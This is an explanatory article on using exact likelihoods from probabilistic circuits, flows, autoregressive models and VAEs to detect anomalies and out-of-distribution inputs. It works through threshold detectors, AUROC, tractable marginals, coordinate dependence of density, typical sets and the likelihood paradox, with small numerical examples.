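# Exact Likelihoods for Detecting Anomalies and Out-of-Distribution Inputs

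## How exact likelihoods are computed and used to flag unfamiliar inputs

Anomaly detection is the task of finding observations that depart from what is normal, such as a fraudulent card payment or a scan that shows a tumour. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the closely related task of deciding whether an input comes from the distribution that produced a model's training data. The methods overlap heavily, although "anomaly" better describes a single odd record and "OOD" better describes data from another source. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, point out that detectors must often be built without labelled anomalies, and that when a few are available, they seldom cover everything that can go wrong. Most methods therefore learn what normal data look like and treat departures as suspect.

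One way to flag unfamiliar inputs is to fit a probability distribution to normal data. The model learns a function p(x), the likelihood, which gives the probability of each possible input x, or the probability density if the data are continuous. The model would hardly ever generate an input with a very low p(x). Some modern models only allow p(x) to be estimated or bounded. Others give it exactly, and one family, probabilistic circuits, also gives exact probabilities for any part of an input. Whether exact likelihoods make for better detectors is largely an empirical question.

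The idea of using a density model to flag unfamiliar inputs is more than thirty years old. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, noted that industrial users found it hard to show that a trained neural network would stay reliable in routine use. He identified novel inputs, which differ significantly from the training data, as an important source of error, and tested a numerical measure of novelty on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, cite him for the rule that later work adopted, which is to train a density model alongside the classifier and refuse to classify any input whose density is too low, because the classifier probably saw too few examples in that region to make a reliable decision. Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*,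 had proposed a similar design for fault monitoring, where the training data may not include every class of fault. In his design, one model describes the density of the inputs and another tells the known classes apart.

### The threshold detector

Ruff and colleagues define anomalies as inputs with p(x) ≤ τ, where p is the density of normal data and τ is a threshold. The threshold is set by α, the share of normal inputs one is willing to flag by mistake. The inputs with density above τ form the smallest region that holds a share 1 − α of the normal data. For a standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and α = 0.05, that region is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. The density at its two ends is about 0.058, so the detector flags any value with a density of 0.058 or less.

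In most applications the true density is unknown, so practitioners estimate it with a fitted model and choose the threshold from data as well. Suppose a bank has kept 1,000 normal transactions out of training and accepts false alarms on 5% of normal transactions. It computes p(x) for each of the 1,000 and sets the threshold at the fiftieth lowest value. It then flags any new transaction whose p(x) is at or below that threshold.

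Keeping those 1,000 out of training matters because a model usually fits its training data a little better than new data from the same source. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured its fit in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of values in the image. Lower means more likely. The result was 3.386 for the training images and 3.464 for the test images, a difference of about 240 bits over the 3,072 values in an image. A threshold set using the training images would therefore raise somewhat more false alarms than planned.

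Software nearly always works with log p(x), since the likelihood of an input with thousands of values can be too small for a computer to store. The logarithm preserves the order of the inputs, so the detector flags the same inputs as it would using p(x). Many papers use −log p(x) as an anomaly score, so that a higher score means a stranger input.

The right α depends on how harmful missed anomalies and false alarms are. In medical diagnosis or fraud detection, a missed anomaly is serious, so a large α makes sense. In a system that monitors a huge stream of readings, the same α would produce more false alarms than operators could handle.

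The method also assumes that normal data concentrate in a limited region that the threshold can enclose, and that the training data are mostly clean. If a type of fraud occurs often enough among the "normal" records, the model learns to assign it a high likelihood. A threshold on p(x) also doesn't use any knowledge of what anomalies look like. Ruff and colleagues observe that several classic methods implicitly treat anomalies as equally likely everywhere in the input space, which is a reasonable default when nothing is known about them but a poor one when faults have typical forms.

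Estimating a whole density amounts to estimating the boundaries for every α at once, even if only one is used, and with too few samples the estimate can be biased. Some methods skip the density and learn a single boundary directly. Estimating the density takes more data, but it lets the user rank all inputs from ordinary to strange and move the threshold later without retraining.

For continuous data, p(x) is a density, not a probability, so it can exceed 1. For example, a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its mean. Getting a probability requires integrating the density over a region, but the detector only compares densities at single points.

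### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC

At a given threshold, the detection rate (or true-positive rate) is the share of anomalies that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of normal inputs that it flags. Changing the threshold to flag more inputs never lowers either rate. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to avoid choosing a threshold, which is to plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate over all thresholds and measure the area under the resulting receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This area, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly drawn anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly drawn normal input. Ties count as half, as the formula in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) shows.

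Suppose three normal inputs have log-likelihoods of −10, −12 and −15, and two anomalies have −14 and −20. Pairing each anomaly with each normal input gives six pairs. The anomaly at −20 is below all three normal inputs, and the one at −14 is below two of them. The anomaly therefore has the lower likelihood in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that anomalies tend to get higher likelihoods than normal inputs.

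The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no one would use, and it ignores how rare anomalies are, which affects how useful an alarm is. If 100 of 100,000 transactions are fraudulent, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate catches 95 frauds and raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is real. For this reason, *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* reports precision-based results separately for each proportion of OOD data.

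Papers often also report FPR95, but its definition varies. Paplhám and colleagues define it as the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* defines it as the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better under both definitions, but the two numbers are not interchangeable.

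### Circuits of sums and products

A probabilistic circuit computes p(x) from simple distributions by multiplying and taking weighted averages. Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck, in *Probabilistic Circuits*, brought a number of older model families together under that name. The main one is the sum-product network, which Poon and Domingos (2011), in *Sum-Product Networks*, introduced. A circuit is a graph whose connections all run in one direction, without loops, and it has three kinds of node. *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) gives their values in a compact formula, which in words comes to this:

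- A leaf holds a simple distribution over one variable, such as a table of probabilities or a bell curve. Its value is the probability or density of what was observed.
- A product node multiplies the values of its children.
- A sum node takes a weighted average of the values of its children, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1.

The value of the topmost node, the root, is p(x). Each node's value depends only on its children's values, so a program can start at the leaves and work upwards, using each connection once. The time this takes is proportional to the size of the circuit.

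A product node treats the groups of variables below it as independent. A sum node is a mixture that acts as if one child were chosen at random, with the weights as probabilities. Combining the two lets a small circuit represent a large mixture. Suppose a product node has ten children, each a two-way mixture over its own pair of variables. Written out in full, this is a mixture of 1,024 components, but the circuit stores only ten sums.

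An arbitrary graph of sums and products does not give correct probabilities for parts of an input. Two conditions on the structure make sure that it does. Call the set of variables that occur below a node its scope. A circuit is *smooth* if all children of any sum node have the same scope. It is *decomposable* if the children of any product node have scopes that do not overlap. (Poon and Domingos say "complete" for smooth, and they prove their main result under a condition slightly weaker than decomposability.)

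The conditions let the program handle a missing variable B. The probability of the remaining variables is the sum of p(x) over all values of B, or an integral if B is continuous. At a sum node, one can sum each child over B first and take the weighted average afterwards. At a product node, decomposability guarantees that B occurs below at most one child, so the other factors do not depend on B and can be moved outside the sum. Repeating these steps moves the summation down the graph to the leaves for B. Each of those leaves is a complete distribution, so it sums to 1. The program therefore sets every leaf for B to 1, or to 0 if it works with logarithms, and runs the same upward pass as before.

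The shortcut of setting all leaves to 1 can give the wrong total when a circuit is not smooth or not decomposable. Suppose a sum node gives weight 0.5 to a product over two binary variables, A and B, and weight 0.5 to a leaf over A alone. This circuit is not smooth. Its values over the four possible inputs add up to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, because the leaf over A contributes each of its values twice, once for each value of B. The shortcut gives 1, which is too low. A product of two leaves that both describe A, each with probability 0.5 for either value, is not decomposable. Its two values are 0.25 each and add up to 0.5, but the shortcut gives 1, which is too high. Poon and Domingos show that the errors run in these directions in general. They also show that a circuit that breaks the rules can still be right as a whole by chance, but that their conditions are necessary for every part of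 the circuit to be right.

This property is unusual among probabilistic models. Leland (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models*, notes that computing marginals, the probabilities of some variables with the others summed out, is #P-hard in general. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, a problem with no known efficient method. In a smooth and decomposable circuit, computing the marginal for any subset of the variables takes time proportional to the circuit's size. *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) adds the only other requirement, that the leaves be easy to integrate, as tables and bell curves are.

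By the product rule, the probability of q given the evidence e is p(q, e) divided by p(e), so computing it takes two upward passes and a division. One upward pass and one downward pass give the marginals of all the variables at once, since these come from the derivatives of the root with respect to the leaves.

Whether a model is tractable depends on the query. Choi and colleagues group queries about a distribution into classes, such as the probability of a complete input, a marginal, or the single most probable input. Following their definition, ICLR Blogposts' *Probabilistic Circuits for Uncertainty Quantification* calls a kind of model tractable for a class of queries if it answers every query in that class in time polynomial in the model's size. Smooth and decomposable circuits are tractable for complete inputs, marginals and conditionals. To be tractable for the most probable input,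 they must also be deterministic, meaning that at most one child of each sum node is non-zero for any complete input. A threshold detector does not have to find the most probable input, so its circuit does not have to be deterministic.

These advantages come with limits on what circuits can express. Poon and Domingos acknowledge that many distributions have no sum-product network of reasonable size, and that whether the remaining distributions are good enough for real data is an empirical question. In *Probabilistic Deep Learning using Random Sum-Product Networks*, Peharz, Trapp and colleagues (2018) mention a known class of distributions that neural networks can represent compactly but sum-product networks with single-variable leaves cannot. They consider the example somewhat academic and point out that richer leaves avoid the problem.

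A common way to learn a circuit's structure from data is to split the records into clusters to create sum nodes, split the variables into roughly independent groups to create product nodes, and repeat. Peharz and colleagues instead split the variables at random and trained only the numbers in the circuit, using gradient descent as one would for a neural network. The result ran about ten times slower than an ordinary network of similar size, which they attributed mainly to their simple implementation. The ICLR Blogposts review describes later designs that regroup the nodes into large array operations suited to graphics processors.

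### An example with two variables

A simple circuit has two binary variables, A and B. Its root is a sum node with two children, each a product of two leaves. The first child has weight 0.6 and leaves with P(A=1) = P(B=1) = 0.9. The second has weight 0.4 and leaves with P(A=1) = P(B=1) = 0.1. A and B could represent two warning lights on a machine that is either under load, when both lights are usually on, or idle, when both are usually off. The circuit is smooth because both children of the root cover A and B, and decomposable because each product has one leaf for A and one for B.

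The middle column of the table shows the upward pass when the first light is on and the second is off (A = 1, B = 0). The last column shows the pass for a record in which the reading of B is missing.

| Node | A = 1, B = 0 | A = 1, B missing |
|---|---|---|
| First component, leaf for A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First component, leaf for B | 0.1 | 1 |
| First product | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Second component, leaf for A | 0.1 | 0.1 |
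| Second component, leaf for B | 0.9 | 1 |
| Second product | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Root | 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.09 | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 |

The combination has a probability of 0.09, although neither value is unusual on its own. The same kind of pass gives p(A=1) = 0.58 and p(B=0) = 0.42. A detector that checked each light separately would not flag the record, and multiplying the two figures, as if the lights were independent, would still give 0.24. The record is unusual because the lights disagree, and only the joint distribution contains that information.

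The four possible records have probabilities 0.49 (both lights on), 0.33 (both off), and 0.09 for each of the two in which one light is on and the other is off. A threshold of 0.1 flags only those last two. A machine in perfect order produces one of them 18% of the time, so the false-alarm rate is 18%. With so few possible inputs, the only way to get fewer false alarms is to flag nothing, but real data allow a finer choice of threshold.

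The conditional probability shows more precisely what is unusual. If A is on, B is off with probability 0.09 / 0.58, or about 0.155, compared with 0.42 when A is unknown. This is because an input with A on has a 93% chance of coming from the first component (0.54 / 0.58), where B is rarely off.

If the reading of B is missing, the score is 0.58, computed without guessing a value for B. That score should not be compared with the threshold of 0.1, because leaving out a binary variable can only raise the probability. A partial record needs a threshold computed from the same variables in normal records.

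### What flows, autoregressive models and VAEs compute

Circuits are not alone in giving an exact p(x). A normalizing flow is a neural network f that turns each input x into a point z = f(x) of the same dimension, and that one can run backwards without loss. Training shapes f so that the transformed data look like draws from a simple distribution q, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of x then follows from the change-of-variables formula, which Nalisnick and colleagues use in this form:

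log p(x) = log q(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f stretches or shrinks a small volume around x. A one-dimensional example shows why the second term is needed. If f(x) = x / 2, data with a standard deviation of 2 become data with a standard deviation of 1. At x = 0 the Gaussian density q is 0.399, but the original data are spread twice as wide, so their density there is 0.399 multiplied by 1/2, the derivative of f.

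Computing the determinant for a general network with thousands of inputs would take too much computation, so flows use layers whose determinants are easy to compute. A common layer copies half of the variables unchanged and scales and shifts the other half by amounts that depend on the copied half. The logarithm of its determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scale factors.

The formula requires a value for every variable. Leaving one out means integrating p(x) over all its possible values, and this integral generally has no closed form because the networks inside f mix that variable with the others. Approximating the integral numerically is feasible for one missing value but not for several hundred missing pixels.

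An autoregressive model puts the variables in a fixed order and predicts each from those before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

PixelCNN, an image model that Nalisnick and colleagues also tested, works this way. The network outputs each factor directly, so p(x) is exact. Some marginals are also exact. For example, the product of the first hundred factors is the probability of the first hundred variables. The probability of the next variables given all the earlier ones is exact too. Peharz and colleagues stress that queries that do not fit the order remain intractable. If the first twenty variables are binary and missing, computing the exact probability of the rest means summing over 2²⁰ cases, which takes more than a million runs of the model, and each additional missing binary variable doubles that number.

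A variational autoencoder (VAE) does not give an exact p(x) even for a complete input. It assumes that each input arises from a hidden code z, which has a simple distribution p(z), and that a neural network turns the code into a distribution p(x | z) over inputs. The likelihood of x is then the integral of p(x | z) p(z) over all codes, and this has no closed form. A second network, the encoder, supplies for each x a distribution q(z | x) over the codes that could have produced it, and with its help one can compute a lower bound:

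log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation E is over codes drawn from q(z | x) and measures how well they reproduce x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. The bound is lower than the true value by the KL divergence between q(z | x) and the exact distribution of codes given x, which is the encoder's error on that input.

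The encoder's error varies between inputs, which is a problem for a detector because it can change how inputs rank. For example, an input with a true log-likelihood of −100 and an encoder error of 5 has a bound of −105, which is lower than the bound of −104 for an input with a true log-likelihood of −103 and an error of 1. This may not always hurt detection. The encoder is trained on normal data and may well do worse on unfamiliar inputs, which would lower their scores further and might even improve detection.

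The table compares how the models handle each query. "Approximate" covers methods such as averaging over random samples, which Choi and colleagues describe as having few or no guarantees.

| Model | Probability or density of a complete input | Marginals | Conditionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth and decomposable circuit | Exact | Exact, for any subset | Exact, for any subsets |
| Normalizing flow | Exact | Approximate in general | Approximate in general |
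| Autoregressive model | Exact | Exact if the observed variables come first in the order | Exact if the query fits the order |
| VAE | Lower bound or sampling estimate | Approximate | Approximate |

A circuit has an advantage in exactness over a flow or an autoregressive model when the detector has to score part of an input, or one part given another, but not when it scores a complete input.

### Exact answers from a wrong model

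An exact likelihood is exactly what the fitted model implies, but the model may describe the data badly. Suppose someone models the two warning lights with a circuit that has a single product node, so that A and B are independent, each on with probability 0.58. This circuit is smooth and decomposable, and it gets both single-variable probabilities right. Its joint probabilities are 0.34 for both on, 0.24 for each of the two disagreements and 0.18 for both off. These figures are computed exactly, but they rank the inputs wrongly, because the idle machine scores lower than either disagreement even though it is a normal state that occurs a third of the time.

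Training gives only partial protection against this. The usual method, maximum likelihood, adjusts the model to maximise the average log p(x) over the training data. Nalisnick and colleagues note that this is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model, estimated on the training sample. This objective evaluates the model only at the training points. Far from those points, where anomalies tend to be, only the model's structure and the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 constrain the likelihoods. In experiments with images, both exact and approximate models have given some OOD images higher likelihoods than in-distribution ones, which is known as the likelihood paradox.

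A model can fit the joint distribution well and still produce poor conditionals. The ICLR Blogposts review warns that training optimizes the likelihood of whole records, while a conditional is a ratio computed afterwards, which can be systematically overconfident or underconfident even when the overall density looks fine.

### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain classifications

A classifier's uncertainty is a sensible way to flag ambiguous inputs without a density model, but it doesn't measure how unlikely the input itself is, as a threshold on p(x) does. A classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of each label y for a given input x. The predictive entropy measures how evenly this probability is spread across the labels, and is highest when all labels look equally likely. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, describes a rejection rule of this type, which passes a case to a human expert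 if the largest class probability falls below a threshold.

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a class given x is p(x | class) × P(class) / p(x). Dividing by p(x) removes the information about how common such inputs are, leaving only the comparison between the classes. Take two equally frequent classes whose inputs follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at −1 and +1. At x = 0 the classifier is split evenly and its entropy is at its maximum, yet inputs are densest there, with p(x) = 0.24. At x = 10 the classifier puts all but about two billionths of its probability on the second class, while p(x) is around 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. A rule that rejects high-entropy inputs therefore rejects the most typical input and accepts one that the training data would practically never contain.

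Bayesian methods try to separate doubt due to noisy labels from doubt due to lack of knowledge. Paplhám and colleagues argue that the second kind, though it seems closer to unfamiliarity, is a different quantity, because it shrinks as training data accumulate and the contrast between two input distributions does not. They compared fourteen methods on CIFAR-10 test images that each had about fifty human labels. They ranked the methods by OOD detection and then by how well each found inputs where the classifier did worse than the best possible classifier. The correlation between the rankings was 0.18 for OOD images similar to the training data and 0.04 for more distant ones, so a method's rank on one task barely predicted its rank on the other.

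A joint model of inputs and labels can both classify an input and compute its likelihood. Peharz (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* that a network trained only for p(y | x) offers no meaningful way to predict some features from others while ignoring the label. A model of p(x, y) does, because summing over y gives p(x). Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) then gives p(y | x), and a circuit computes both p(x) and p(y | x) exactly.

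Whether such a circuit's p(x) is useful still depends on how the circuit is trained. The random sum-product networks of Peharz and colleagues have one output per class, and their training objective combines the likelihood of the data with the accuracy of the class probabilities, in proportions the user sets. At one extreme, the objective uses only the class probabilities. These depend on the ratios between the outputs, so multiplying all the outputs for an input by the same factor would leave the objective unchanged. The objective therefore does not tie p(x) to how often such inputs occur. The circuit still computes p(x) exactly, but there is no particular reason to expect a low value to indicate an unfamiliar input.

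## Mathematical results on what a likelihood threshold can detect

### When a density threshold is the best possible test

If the density q of anomalies were known, the best detector would flag the inputs with the highest ratio q(x)/p(x), where p is the density of normal data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this rule gives the highest detection rate at every false-alarm rate. Flagging a small region around x raises the detection rate in proportion to q(x) and the false-alarm rate in proportion to p(x), so the regions with the highest ratio add the most detections for a given increase in false alarms.

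If anomalies are equally likely everywhere in a bounded region containing the normal data, then q(x) is a constant c and the ratio is c/p(x), so the inputs with the lowest p(x) have the highest ratios. In this case, no detector can beat a threshold on p(x), provided that p is the true density. Bishop justified the threshold this way for a single accept-or-reject decision, and *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) later extended the result to the whole ROC curve. Because −log p(x) ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio, it also achieves the highest possible AUROC.

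How well a likelihood threshold detects faults depends on q, as the machine with two warning lights shows. Both lights are on in 49% of normal records and both are off in 33%. If faults produce all four possible records equally often, flagging the two in which only one light is on catches half of the faults at a false-alarm rate of 18%, and no other rule does better at that rate. If the only fault is a power failure that turns both lights off, the same rule catches no faults. A threshold on p(x) high enough to catch the failure would flag 51% of normal records, whereas a rule that flagged only records with both lights off would catch every failure and flag 33% of normal records.

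The threshold can be optimal even when anomalies aren't uniform. Järve and colleagues derive a more general condition, which requires the ratio q(x)/p(x) to depend on x only through p(x) and to rise as p(x) falls. The first requirement means that q takes the same value at all inputs with the same p. Both requirements hold if normal data follow a standard Gaussian and anomalies follow a Gaussian with the same centre and twice the standard deviation. The condition fails if the anomalies are centred at 2, because x = 2 and x = −2 have the same p but very different q.

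The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls density estimation on the training set the best OOD detection method possible in theory. That is true under the conditions above, but uniformly distributed anomalies are a strange assumption for photographs. An image with uniformly random pixel values looks like television static, and few applications mainly need to detect static.

### Density depends on the coordinates

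Whether a distribution is uniform also depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a factory makes cubes whose edge length x lies between 0 and 1 with density p(x) = 2x, so longer edges are more common. The density is 1.8 for a cube with edge 0.9 and 0.2 for one with edge 0.1, so the smaller cube looks more anomalous.

If the factory records the area of a face instead, u = x², the change-of-variables formula divides the density by the derivative of x², which gives 2x / 2x = 1 for every cube. The areas are uniform, so density no longer ranks the cubes. Recording the volume, v = x³, gives 2x / 3x² = 2 / (3x), which reverses the original ranking. The density is now about 0.74 for the large cube and 6.7 for the small one. All three densities are exact and describe the same cubes, but a detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% flags edges below 0.22 if it uses lengths and edges above 0.97 if it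 uses volumes.

Le Lan and Dinh prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2020) that this can happen in any number of dimensions. The face area came out uniform because x² is the cumulative distribution function of the edge length, meaning the share of cubes with edges no longer than x. With several variables, replacing each by its cumulative probability given the variables before it turns any strictly positive density on a convex region into a uniform one.

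The same paper proves two stronger results. First, stretching a single coordinate can give the points almost any set of densities, as long as the desired values vary continuously and stay above some positive number. Second, densities can change even when the final distribution is fixed in advance. For any two points in two or more dimensions, there is an invertible map that swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. A flow that turns data into a standard Gaussian can therefore put a given input near the centre or far from it, and the codes will be exactly Gaussian either way.

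Le Lan and Dinh start from the principle that, with unlimited data, whether something is anomalous should not depend on how it is recorded. Their maps are contrived, and they accept that practitioners rarely design features to mislead a detector. But cameras and image processing also transform data, and those transformations were not chosen with anomaly detection in mind. To show the effect on ordinary colour values, they generated 15,625 pixels, nearly all close to black, with a few white ones. The near-black colours fill a volume a thousand times larger than the white ones, so both have the same density, about 0.001. A threshold between 0.0001 and 0.001 then passes the white pixels but flags a dark grey that has a density of 0.0001 and that a viewer would hardly notice.

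A ratio of two densities does not have this problem, because a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor. For the cubes, a reference density r that is uniform over edge lengths gives r(x) = 1 and p/r = 2x. In terms of volume, p becomes 2 / (3x) and r becomes 1 / (3x²), so their ratio is still 2x. A threshold on p(x) alone is equivalent to a threshold on the ratio of p to a density that is uniform in whatever coordinates the data use.

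Choosing coordinates thus amounts to making an assumption about how anomalies are distributed. Järve and colleagues conjecture that a transformation of the space can always make anomalies uniform. Le Lan and Dinh's construction does this for any anomaly density q that is strictly positive on a convex region, but it requires knowing q. In the new coordinates, normal data with original density p has density p/q, so thresholding that density gives the likelihood-ratio test again.

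For discrete data, p(x) is a probability, and one-to-one relabelling doesn't change it. A warning-light record with probability 0.09 keeps that probability whatever codes the machine uses for "on" and "off". The objection therefore doesn't apply to a circuit over binary or categorical variables. Nor does it apply to the conditional probability of a discrete variable b given a continuous variable a, since re-expressing a changes p(a, b) and p(a) by the same factor. Merging or splitting categories, however, can change the probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh give the example of text, where the probabilities depend on how the text is divided into units and whether different forms of a word are treated as the same.

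*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) keeps the density model but bases the score on the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the model's parameters. Re-expressing the data adds a term to log p(x) that depends on x but not on the parameters, so the term drops out of the gradient. This may be why likelihood works well for training, which uses only gradients, even where its value is a poor anomaly score.

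### Typical sets in high dimensions

Samples from a high-dimensional distribution may almost never fall near the point where its density is highest. For example, a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, has a log-density at x equal to a constant minus half the squared length of x. The squared length of a sample is the sum of 3,072 terms that each average 1, so it is close to 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. At the origin it is 0. The log-density is therefore about 1,536 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher at the origin than at a typical sample, so the density is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times as high. Samples still almost never fall near the origin because the region around it has so little volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by 2³⁰⁷².

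A low-density threshold can't flag the origin, where the log-density is 1,536 nats above the average for samples. The samples' log-densities have a standard deviation of about 39 nats, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags only inputs with log-densities roughly 65 nats or more below that average.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest likelihood, but no sample looks like it. They conjecture that something similar happens in deep models that give high likelihoods to kinds of image the models never generate. If so, a detector should check whether an input belongs to the typical set, the set of inputs whose −log p(x) is close to its average over the distribution. For the Gaussian, the typical set is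 a thin shell about 55 units from the centre.

This doesn't contradict the result that a density threshold is optimal when anomalies are uniformly distributed. Uniform anomalies would almost never land near the origin either, so accepting that small region misses almost none of them. The typical set matters if anomalies concentrate in regions with high density but little total probability.

It is less clear whether the typical set is the right set to use. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) consider independent binary variables that each equal 1 with probability 0.75. With 100 variables, typical sequences have about 75 ones. The sequence of all ones is not typical, though it is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 ones. Replacing one of those sequences in the typical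 set with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability. The typical set is small and contains nearly all the probability, but the same is true of this new set, so these properties can't be a reason to prefer the typical set.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that what counts as typical depends on which feature one measures. The origin's length is far from typical, but the average of its coordinates is typical, since that average is close to 0 for nearly all samples. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 has a typical length (its squared length is exactly 3,072), so it passes a test based on density, but the average of its coordinates is 55 standard deviations from the mean for samples.

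The origin's high density also depends on the choice of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh describe the same Gaussian by direction and distance from the centre. The density then includes a factor for the volume at each distance, and it peaks close to the shell where the samples are.

### The entropy identity

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer an explanation that needs no geometry. The entropy H(q) is the average of −log q(x) over inputs from q, and measures how spread out q is. To find the average log-likelihood that p gives to inputs from q, add and subtract log q:

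E_q[log p] = E_q[log q] − E_q[log q − log p] = −H(q) − KL(q ‖ p)

For in-distribution data q is the same as p, the divergence is zero, and the average is −H(p). Under a perfect model, OOD data therefore score higher on average exactly when

H(p) > H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

This happens when the OOD data are much less varied than the normal data but not too far from them. The training objective doesn't prevent this, because H(q) doesn't depend on the model.

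Suppose normal inputs follow the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and OOD inputs follow a Gaussian with the same mean and half the standard deviation, like photographs with the contrast turned down. The OOD distribution has about 2,129 nats less entropy than the distribution of normal inputs, and its KL divergence from that distribution is about 977 nats. Even a model that matches the distribution of normal inputs exactly therefore gives OOD inputs a higher log-likelihood on average, by the difference of about 1,152 nats.

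A higher average log-likelihood for OOD inputs does not guarantee that most of them score higher than normal inputs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem bound how often they do with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity is far from its mean. If μ is the difference between the averages and σ² is the sum of the log-likelihood's variances on the two kinds of input, an OOD input outscores a normal one with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the Gaussian example σ² is 1,632, so this happens in more than 99.8% of pairs, and the AUROC of the perfect model is below 0.002.

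The argument for real images is only qualitative, because nobody can reliably measure their entropies in thousands of dimensions. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the reversals in experiments run in the expected direction, with simpler images scoring higher than the more complex training images. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the idea by raising the entropy. They added random noise to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset and scored them with a flow trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC rose from close to 0 to close to 1 once the standard deviation of the noise passed about 0.01.

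That result fits the entropy explanation but doesn't isolate entropy as the cause, because noise can also move the images further from the training distribution and so raise the divergence. Kim and Yoon acknowledge that they can't control the divergence, but they cite earlier work in which reducing OOD images to a constant colour made the reversal worse. This suggests that noise doesn't help merely by destroying the images' content.

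For continuous data, entropy, like density, changes with the coordinates, while KL divergence does not. How much of a reversal is attributed to entropy therefore depends on how the data are recorded. Scoring inputs by log p(x) − log r(x), for some reference density r, cancels the entropy of the OOD data, since the score's average over that data is KL(q ‖ r) − KL(q ‖ p). Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suggest that this cancellation is why likelihood-ratio scores do well.

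### Estimation error as the rival explanation

Zhang and colleagues argue that OOD images can't have a high density under the true distribution. No one would expect to draw a house number from the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, even with infinitely many draws. If the two kinds of image never overlap, the true density of every house number is zero, and a threshold on the true density detects them all. KL(q ‖ p) is then infinite, so no difference in entropy can offset it. A change of coordinates also can't make a zero density positive. Any model that gives house numbers a high likelihood must then be wrong.

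A very small error in a model can make it score every OOD input higher than every normal one. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million possible inputs, and there are 10,000 OOD inputs that never occur. If a model spreads 1% of the probability evenly over the OOD inputs and the rest evenly over the normal ones, each OOD input has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and each normal input has a probability of 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. The model's average log-likelihood on normal data is only 0.01 nats below that of the true distribution. With 100 OOD inputs, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough, and the average falls by only 0.0001 nats. For comparison, the gap between training and test images in Nalisnick and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model was about 166 nats.

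The same example shows that the lower the entropy of the OOD data, the smaller the estimation error needed to reverse the ranking. The entropies of the normal and OOD data are the logarithms of a million and of 10,000, which differ by 4.6 nats. The model had to misplace 1% of its probability, which is e to the power −4.6. If the gap were 1,000 nats, a model could misplace about one part in 10⁴³⁴ of its probability and still rank the OOD inputs level with the normal ones. In practice it would never generate such an input, and its fit to test data would look perfect. The fact that a model never generates house numbers is therefore not evidence for the typical-set explanation over Zhang and colleagues' account.

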